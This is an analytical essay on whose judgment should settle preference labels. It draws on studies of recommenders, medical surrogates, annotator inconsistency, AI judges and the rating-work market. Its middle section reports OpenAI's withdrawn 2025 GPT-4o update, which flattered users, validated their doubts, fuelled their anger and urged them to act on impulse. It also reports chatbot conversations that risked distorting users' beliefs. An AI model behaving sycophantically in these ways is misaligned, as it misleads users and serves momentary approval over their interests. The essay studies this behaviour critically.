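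In a column carried by Valley News (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments from an early version of the paper. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. The members of each pair sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. They then swapped places, saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. They predicted fairly well, but a recommender built on ratings from 454 people did much better.

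The recommender had only the partner's four ratings to go on, plus what other people's ratings showed about how the jokes were related. A simple way to combine the two is a regression:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \bar{r} + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3 + b_4 d_4$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the new joke's average rating. Each $d$ is how far the person rated one of the four known jokes above or below its average, and each $b$ is a weight estimated from other people's ratings. Suppose the new joke averages 5 out of 10. A boomerang joke has a weight of 0.4 because people who like it tend to like the new joke too, a pun has a weight of −0.2 because people who like it tend not to like the new joke, and the other two jokes have weights of zero. Someone who rated the boomerang joke three points above average and the pun one point above average is predicted to rate the new joke 5 + (0.4 × 3) − (0.2 × 1) =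 6.

Much of that prediction is just the joke's average, which a friend doesn't know. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a person's rating $y$ of an item as a sum of four parts:

$$y = q + \mu + \tau + \varepsilon$$

The item's general appeal is $q$, the person's generosity with ratings is $\mu$, and the match between this person and this item is $\tau$. The mood and circumstances of the occasion, which nobody can forecast, are $\varepsilon$. A friend's special knowledge is mostly about $\tau$. To estimate $q$, the friend has little more than their own reaction to the joke, while the recommender has hundreds of reactions. A friend who understands the partner's sense of humour very well could therefore still predict the partner's ratings less accurately than the recommender does.

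The recommender's margin over human forecasters may have been small. *It's No Joke*, a blog post quoting a Forbes article about the research, gives figures for 75 pairs and 33 jokes. The recommender correctly picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for human forecasters, although 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. If the task was to pick the funnier of two jokes, guessing would be right half the time, so both were closer to chance than to perfect accuracy.

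People were nevertheless reluctant to rely on the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues trace this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. A reason like "She likes puns" is easier to follow than a weight of −0.2. But a company that kept human raters for this reason would be paying for forecasts that seem easier to understand and aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Where people did better

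An older study, *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* (Sinha and Swearingen, 2001), found that users' friends consistently gave better recommendations than six online systems that recommended books or films. Those systems are now a quarter of a century old, and the friends had an easier task than the museum visitors, because a friend who can recommend any book can choose a safe one, while the visitors had to predict reactions to jokes that somebody else had picked. Users did find many of the systems' suggestions new and unexpected, while friends mostly reminded them of interests they already had.

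Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (2008), in *Who predicts better?*, compared people's predictions with those of the recommender on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Active members looked at another member's profile and predicted that member's ratings. The recommender was more accurate on average, but some members beat it. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020), in *Recommendation as Generalization*, cite the study as showing that even strangers can outperform a recommender when the user's profile is atypical.

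A plausible explanation is that this kind of recommender relies on people with similar ratings. Someone who loves both slasher films and silent comedies may have few close matches in the data, but a human can look at the list and guess what the films have in common. Hired raters might therefore still help predict the tastes of unusual users. However, the MovieLens members could study a whole profile, while a rater who sees a single request usually can't tell that its writer is unusual.

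Users presumably know their own taste best. Chen and colleagues tested this with data from MovieLens, which in 2023 and 2024 asked members to guess how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. For 551 guesses that members followed with an actual rating at least a day later, the researchers compared the guesses with the site's predictions and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

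| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| Combination of all the machine forecasts | 0.59 | 66% |
| Recommender based on similar films | 0.56 | 67% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 62% |

Members were clearly better than the trained recommenders at predicting how many stars they would give a film. They also put more pairs of films in the right order, but that lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Adding a member's guess to everything the recommenders had reduced the average squared error by 26%, so members knew something about their own tastes that wasn't in the ratings, perhaps that they had disliked a film's trailer.

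Only about 2% of the 26,020 guesses led to a usable rating, and people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy. A member who has predicted four stars may also feel inclined to give four. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members had rated before reporting them as unseen. The guesses still correlated at 0.67 with those earlier ratings, which the guesses couldn't have influenced, though a faint memory of the film may have helped. On these older, heavily rated films, the machines did at least as well as the members.

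The members' guesses were still only forecasts, and they were off by 0.61 stars on average. People are the authority on whether they like a film they have watched, but they can be wrong about whether they will like it next month. Such errors matter a great deal when the forecast is about life support.

### Relatives' predictions of medical wishes

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a close relative. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. The *best interests* standard asks instead what would be best for the patient. Few people leave written instructions, and those instructions often don't fit the situation that arises, according to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

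In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes. Researchers can't check a prediction with an unconscious patient, so the studies used imagined situations. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* gives the example of a stroke that has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Patients said which treatments they would want, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient needed to stay alive.

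Surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* adds that surrogates whom patients had chosen were not significantly more accurate than next of kin assigned by law. The 68% figure is an average, and individual studies vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement rates from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) nevertheless treats 68% as a level that surrogates rarely exceed.

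It is hard to know what 68% means without knowing how often patients gave the more popular answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, makes it possible to check. Patients imagined having a stroke and chose between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and an alternative. Their surrogates predicted 76.5% of the choices correctly, but Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.18 down to −0.02, which is no better than chance. The published counts show what would have happened if a forecaster had ignored the individual and always named the patients' more popular answer:

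| Choice | Surrogates correct | More popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| tPA or an adaptive trial, which changes as results come in | 49% | 58% |

Predicting the most common answer for every patient, which is right as often as the majority share, was more accurate than the surrogates every time. The comparison slightly overstates this method's accuracy, because the most common answer came from the same patients it was used to predict. Few of them can have had settled views about joining a stroke trial, and a surrogate can't do much to predict an answer that the patient makes up on the spot. Still, these surrogates would have been more accurate if they had relied on a survey instead of what they knew of the patient. *Artificial intelligence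 and medical futility* calls surrogates in general "no more reliable than chance". That fits the kappas in the stroke study, but the pooled figure is better than chance if most of the questions had two possible answers.

Some surrogates were probably not trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Hired raters have the same problem when they aren't told whose standard to apply.

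The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict better when families discuss these decisions beforehand. The 2006 review found no significant benefit from earlier discussions. *I Wish I Knew*, an article about older couples, suggests that talking mainly makes surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two more encouraging studies from the 1990s. In one, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, surrogates who listened to the patient discussing their values with a researcher did better than those who didn't. Hearing patients discuss their values may therefore help, but discussion alone seems to raise surrogates' confidence more reliably than their accuracy.

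Patients' own answers are an imperfect standard for judging surrogates. A healthy person who refuses a ventilator in an interview is forecasting what they would want when gravely ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's end-of-life preferences stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A surrogate could therefore match the interview answer and still be wrong about what the patient would now want.

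### Statistical and personalised predictors

Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 to predict incapacitated patients' treatment choices statistically. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that their Patient Preference Predictor would start with a large survey asking people about their circumstances, values and relevant experiences, and what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate a patient's likely choice from characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. If 80% of similar respondents would refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, the model would estimate about an 80% chance that the patient would refuse it too.

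Critics object to basing such a decision on what similar people want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that this threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect the patient's own values and not correlations with race, age or class. The data can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on such records might treat distrust of hospitals as a wish for more treatment.

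In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own data, such as social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their reply to critics, compares it to a "digital psychological twin" but describes it as still to be built. If a patient had written clearly about ventilators, the family could read that without the model. Otherwise, the model would have to infer a view about life support from posts on other subjects. Language models have overgeneralised from users' past chats, so such inferences would need careful checking.

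*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) takes a more cautious approach with a prototype for people who can still speak for themselves. A language model uses the user's way of life, goals and views on trading pain or cost against a longer life to predict whether they would want resuscitation in a given situation, and it explains its prediction. The user's feedback provides first-party labels and informs the next prediction.

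*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI may turn out to be more reliable than surrogates, but acknowledges that research has yet to show how the two compare. In the stroke study, even the crudest possible statistical predictor beat the surrogates, which is some reason to expect statistical predictors to do well. That result does not suggest that a personalised language model would do better than the crude predictor.

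### A prediction is not a decision

Some would object to relying on a predictor even if it were right about every patient, because a correct prediction is not a decision. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because knowing that the patient would consent does not give the surgeon permission to operate. This is a stronger claim than that people are the best judges of their own tastes, since the objection is that their choice would matter even if someone else could predict it perfectly.

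The obvious reply is that relatives are only predicting too, because the patient hasn't made a decision for them to report. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. If the lack of consent rules out acting on the model's prediction, it also rules out acting on the daughter's. If a prediction is the best anyone can get, a more accurate one seems better for the patient.

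This reply works against anyone who defends relatives as forecasters, but relatives may have authority that doesn't depend on their accuracy. A patient who formally appoints her daughter as surrogate has made a choice of her own. She may have made it because she trusts her daughter to weigh things the patient couldn't foresee, and because she wants her family to be able to live with the outcome. It would be odd to overrule the daughter just because a model had a better record of prediction, since the patient didn't appoint her for that. The finding that chosen surrogates predict no better than assigned ones doesn't undermine an appointment made for these reasons.

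Surrogates seem to see their role this way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using predictors. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Many ethicists would object, because substituted judgment is meant to follow the patient's wishes. The article also notes that patients strongly supported predictors in earlier research.

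These positions are easier to reconcile if one person decides and something else supplies the forecast. The daughter could consult a predictor before deciding, knowing that her own guess about her mother's wishes may be no better than a survey. A patient could also state in advance that doctors should follow a predictor. That instruction would give the predictor some authority, which accuracy alone would not.

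### From relatives to hired raters

The argument from consent gives little reason to rely on hired raters. Nobody appointed the rater who picks a condolence note, and the rater's choice doesn't permit anyone to do anything to the user. Users keep their authority because they can reject the draft, edit it or ask for another. Unless a developer has given its raters a real say in how the system behaves, the value of a label meant to predict users' tastes depends only on its accuracy.

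Raters also lack the personal knowledge that made friends and relatives promising forecasters. A recommender predicted people's taste in jokes better than their spouses did, and a stranger who has read one request has even less to go on. But hundreds of people had already rated those jokes, and nobody has rated a condolence note that a chatbot has just written. A reward model or AI judge has to estimate the note's general appeal from its text, and the joke experiment doesn't show how well either can do that.

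Knowing what appeals to people in general seems to help forecasts more than knowing about the individual, at least with current methods. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models. When the researchers predicted choices they had not used to fit their models, information about the person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved it by 1.11 points.

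The other major difference from the hospital is that the user is conscious, so a developer can ask what they want. The user may not answer, however, and MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts about unseen films. The choice of question also matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, participants' rankings of general qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Their written comments were a better guide, as people who had asked for brevity, including in a previous chat, gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues similarly found that MovieLens members' earlier guesses about other films couldn't replace a guess about the specific film. For the condolence note, a developer would probably learn more by asking "Short or long?" before the chatbot starts writing than from a questionnaire about the user's values.

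## ChatGPT's 2025 update: when users' own ratings mislead

A developer that can ask users what they like has less need for paid annotators to predict it, as long as users' answers reflect what they prefer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT, and the people who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The episode tests the premise that a person's own judgment settles what that person prefers, because someone may judge the same answer in several conflicting ways.

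### How the update reached users

ChatGPT was then running on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The balance between these signals affects how the chatbot behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's post describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Another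 change involved ChatGPT's memory of its users, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, with favourable results. In such a test, a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with other users', looking at thumbs clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished in The Star, drew on interviews with employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the copy in Khaleej Times.

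OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't meeting expectations. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model had praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

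OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update may have made an existing problem worse. The Star reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

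### What the testers noticed

Before a launch, some OpenAI staff spend a long time talking to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Several of them said the April version felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these misgivings against good test results and launched the update because trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

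OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who have internalised its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave. That sets them apart from the hired raters who compare condolence notes. The testers may have foreseen that users would tire of a chatbot that praised everything. Someone who talks to a model for hours can notice a habit that is pleasant in one answer but irritating after fifty, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up is usually rating a single answer. Or they may have been applying OpenAI's own standard, which would be extension in Coyne's terms, since the Model Spec discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it.

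OpenAI's account fits the second explanation better. Its testers ask whether a model's answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with the values in the Model Spec, and the company says their own taste plays a part. OpenAI withdrew the update because the behaviour fell short of its expectations. It also looked at user feedback that weekend, but neither post reports that people who had clicked thumbs-up changed their minds. The rollback is therefore good evidence that the testers knew what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that they could forecast what users would think on reflection.

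This is also only one case in which testers were right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had disliked a version that turned out well. That matters because a tester who found something off in every version would also have been right about this one.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which gives the company's own standard more influence. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, an attempt to better measure what users want.

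### Four things called a preference

Suppose the user with the bereaved colleague writes the condolence note without help and asks a chatbot for comments. One possible reply calls the note deeply moving. Another says that it is kind but too long, and suggests cutting the paragraph about the user's own father. The user's "preference" between these replies could mean at least four things:

| What the word could mean | In the example | How it can mislead |
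|---|---|---|
| A click in the moment | The user sees the praise and clicks thumbs-up | The user is reacting to being praised |
| A careful comparison | The user reads both replies and picks the one suggesting a cut | The user doesn't yet know how the colleague will react |
| A later judgment on reflection | A week later, the user wishes the chatbot had mentioned the length | The user may blame the reply for something else that went wrong |
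| What is good for the person | The user keeps a friendship | The user may be wrong about what helps |

The first three come from the user. The fourth is partly a matter of fact, and a friend may see what would help more clearly than the user does.

The premise that people's own judgment settles what they prefer is ambiguous, because their judgment when they click can differ from their later one. If the click settles it, OpenAI's trial users did prefer the flattering model and the company overruled them. If the later judgment settles it, a click is a forecast of what the user will think next week, like the MovieLens members' predictions about unseen films, and it can be wrong.

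Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs that users' ratings in the moment can differ from their later judgments. They used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, take over their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

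In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A user who sends a chatbot's condolence note word for word could also regret it.

The study doesn't track whether individual users later regret a thumbs-up, so it can't show how many ratings they would take back. Users who rate responses may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case at least some of these users would stand by their thumbs-up.

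### Inferring a state of mind from a click

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) describe a general version of this difficulty. Many algorithms predict what people do, but their designers care about something in people's minds that the data don't record. The researchers call inferring the mental state from the behaviour an *inversion problem*, and they compare it to sonar. A submarine records how long a sound takes to return, and its crew needs physics to convert that time into a distance. Similarly, a designer needs a theory of what leads people to click to infer their preferences from their clicks.

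Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags. These empty quickly, so the pantry orders more, then larger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Recording more meals would improve the predictions but wouldn't show that the owner wanted to eat less. A chatbot company that counts daily return visits has the same problem, because people return both to things they value and to things they can't resist.

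Kleinberg et al. also cite an audit of Facebook, whose Feed algorithm ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. The algorithm ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States, or of another religion in India. Yet when researchers surveyed users, they wanted to see posts from these friends about as much as posts from friends of their own race or religion. The audit found no similar down-ranking in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, whom people choose more deliberately.

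Paid experts create inversion problems too. A hospital wants a radiologist's best judgment, but a model trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what a radiologist will say about an X-ray, including when the radiologist is tired. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Similarly, a reward model trained on hurried raters' labels learns to predict hurried ratings.

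One remedy is to ask a small number of people what they think on reflection, and use their survey responses to reinterpret everybody's clicks. Suppose 80% of flattering answers get a thumbs-up, compared with 70% of candid ones. A week later, the developer surveys a few hundred of the users who gave a thumbs-up. Half of those who liked a flattering answer still think it was good, compared with 90% of those who liked a candid one. If nobody who clicked thumbs-down has changed their mind, users on reflection approve of 40% of the flattering answers (0.8 × 0.5) and 63% of the candid ones (0.7 × 0.9), which reverses the ranking. The developer can then apply these rates to millions of clicks on similar answers.

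Kleinberg et al. point out that this correction works only while the link between behaviour and preference stays the same. That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot, because its answers change once the developer trains it on the corrected scores. A correction based on the old kind of flattery might then miss a subtler kind.

The researchers define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and add that nobody can measure true preferences. They don't claim that deliberation always helps, since an automatic response can be better in familiar situations.

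### Preferences that form when someone asks

Inferring a mental state from a rating assumes that the state existed before anyone asked for the rating. Psychologists and political scientists have doubted this assumption for decades, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that these people had answered without holding an opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes.

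In experiments from 1971, people chose one option but rated the one they rejected higher. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Paul Slovic described such preferences as *constructed*, meaning that people form them when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

The political scientist John Zaller suggested that people hold a mixture of considerations and draw on a different sample each time someone asks. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of picking the short condolence note each time. If the answers are independent, two will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A forecaster who knows only that the user leans towards short notes can predict the short one every time and be right 80% of the time. In this case, the user's last answer predicts the next one less accurately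 than an outsider's knowledge of their general leaning does.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbots' answers from 1 to 100, they found 136 pairs in which one annotator had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart, about a fifth of all similar pairs. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

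The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because the exchange contained little to have an opinion about. Fourteen looked like constructed preferences. For instance, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four seemed to reflect confusion or careless reading, and one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

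The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes are. A shift in scores also doesn't always reverse a preference label. If an annotator scores two answers 50 and 40 on one day, and 90 and 80 on another, they have used the scale differently but still preferred the first answer.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various prompts. The researchers chose seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Technical wording seemed to matter most. The rate was 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but only 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. One annotator scored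 one reactor request 100 and the other 0. Across all seven pairs, the researchers counted 11.6% of the 673 paired ratings as inconsistent. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which should count as more harmful.

According to the paper's main text, leaving out the less consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. In the appendix's simulated panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half took part and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% may include both sets of changes. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the changes weren't random.

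The new verdicts were not necessarily better. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's scores varied among different prompts on the same theme, relative to that annotator's usual variation. Someone who separates mild requests from dangerous ones would therefore look less consistent than someone who condemns them all. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model. Harm is also not a matter of taste, so these results are better evidence about raters' reliability than about users' authority over their own preferences.

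### Justifying a choice nobody made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they have just expressed. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per participant, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

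One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". An older experiment found almost the same rate of unnoticed swaps, 87%, when people chose between photographs of faces.

These participants may have had real preferences but remembered the two unfamiliar passages poorly, since the explanation page didn't show the other answer. Some reported nothing wrong but still wrote explanations that matched their original choice. Participants were also judging other people's conversations, and a user might have noticed if the text on the screen no longer answered their question. The experiment is good evidence that a rater's explanation of a label doesn't prove the rater had a settled preference, but it is weaker evidence about users' own preferences.

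AI judges were not reliably steadier. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when the conversation included the model's reasons for its choice, but 51.7% of the time when it included only the choice. When openly pressed to change their choice, the models typically did so about 91% of the time. A developer who asks a judge once, without pressure, doesn't test it this way, but the judge's answer still doesn't reflect a firm preference.

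### How much a careless click is worth

A user may have a clear preference and still click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this for the feature that occasionally shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. The probability that a user picks answer A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the whole population that prefers A and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user with $\eta = 0$ is tossing a coin. A user with $\eta = 1$ picks A with probability $p$, like an attentive person drawn at random from the population.

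Suppose that 80% of people prefer A and attentiveness is 0.2. The chance of a click for A is then 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.56, so an 80–20 split in opinion appears as a 56–44 split in clicks. The chance would be the same if the user gave a real answer one time in five and otherwise clicked at random (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5).

With enough clicks, the developer can still tell which answer is more popular. A thousand clicks would favour A by a margin too large to put down to chance. If the developer knows that $\eta$ is 0.2, it can also recover the original 80% by dividing the six-point lead over an even split by 0.2 and adding the resulting 30 points to 50%. But it would need nearly 40 times as many clicks to estimate that 80% as precisely as it could with fully attentive users.

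Random clicks can also do damage that is hard to see. An attentiveness of 0.2 has the same effect as reversing 40% of fully attentive clicks at random. Wu trained reward models after reversing different shares of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered a model's accuracy at picking the better answer by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers. In the formula above, these shares correspond to attentiveness of about 0.67 and 0.35. Training relies on those score gaps, so a developer that monitors only accuracy could miss the problem.

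It is harder to find out how attentive a user is. If 56% of clicks go to answer A, the users could be careless and 80% of people prefer A, or they could be fully attentive and only 56% prefer it. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li take the two answers from models of different strength and assume that the developer already knows how often people prefer the stronger model's answer. Users who choose that answer about as often as expected count as attentive, and the developer drops the labels of those who seem to choose at random.

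In simulations, keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive produced better chatbots. Their win rate against the untrained version rose from 63% to 67% in one set-up and from 67% to 68% in another. A reward model supplied the attentive users' answers, so the results show that the method can detect random clicking but don't show that it can detect what real people want.

The formula is weak because $p$ describes the population instead of the user. Suppose people prefer the stronger model's answers 80% of the time, but one careful reader likes brevity and picks the weaker model's shorter answers 44% of the time. That reader gets an attentiveness score of 0.2, the same as someone who hardly reads the answers. The method would also have been little help with the April update. If most people enjoy flattery in the moment, a filter for attentive users would keep the attentive users who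 enjoyed it.

### What a user's own label is still worth

A user's own rating can reflect their taste more accurately than a careful annotator's, even when the user rates carelessly. In the earlier example, where 65% of users want the short condolence note, a careful annotator who goes by personal taste matches a randomly chosen user only about 54.5% of the time. A user who reports their own taste one time in five and otherwise clicks at random gets it right 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Always choosing the more popular note would be more accurate than either, at 65%.

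Averaging doesn't remove a reaction that many users share, such as the pleasure of being praised, just as it doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. OpenAI had a vast number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and collecting more would not have helped it detect flattery.

A developer can ask users to reflect, by contacting them a week later or having them compare two answers carefully, but it can't easily make them do it. Cai and Li note that a platform doesn't control what its users ask and can't require them to repeat a judgment. Those who do reply may be unusual. Paid annotators are easier to check, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. The repeats show whether annotators are consistent, but the annotators are still judging what somebody else needs unless the company pays them to report on their own needs.

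Asking people to reflect on their preferences poses a different question, and they can construct their answer to that one too. Many users may say they want honest criticism because it sounds sensible, then dislike getting it. Being asked can even change the preference. In experiments that Wu cites, people whose choice of a face had been secretly switched carried the switched preference into later choices. A later judgment draws on more information than a click, since the user has seen how things turned out, but it is still only one measurement of what the user prefers.

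Some users might still want a flattering chatbot after thinking it over. OpenAI could then remove the flattery for their own good or because it conflicts with company policy, but it couldn't claim to be giving them what they prefer. Their choice may deserve respect for its own sake, as a patient's consent does. OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised them a choice of personalities.

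If what matters is the user's considered view, the user still has the final say, but their click may not be the best forecast of that view. The click, the rater's label, the tester's unease and the AI judge's score are all evidence of it, and none captures it fully. A hired rater might even predict it better than the user's own click where flattery is involved, because praise for someone else's condolence note doesn't flatter the rater. A model trained on users' later judgments might also do better. To find out, a developer would need to collect several of these later judgments from each user as a gold set, then score the original clicks and the other forecasts against it.

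## The market for rating work: which tasks last

AI developers' spending shows how much they think human labels are worth. Between 2023 and late 2026, their spending on human-made training data grew quickly, but several developers also dropped large groups of raters. We can learn about preference labels from either trend only if we distinguish the different kinds of work developers buy and their different reasons for no longer buying it.

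### From ratings to rubrics

In March 2026, The Verge and New York Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes from it, and 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) gives a long extract in Chinese. According to the investigation, ChatGPT's fluency depended on thousands of people at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote examples of what a helpful assistant would say and rated the chatbot's answers.

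By about the start of 2025, people in the industry worried that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements had no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for them.

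Some workers write *rubrics*, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others grade the rubrics or use them to score a chatbot's answers. Workers also write "golden outputs" (ideal answers) and "reasoning traces", which spell out each step towards an answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. For "stumpers", they find requests that the model gets wrong. In projects that the data company Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out a business for days and produce a hundred or more files, which a second team uses to set problems for the model.

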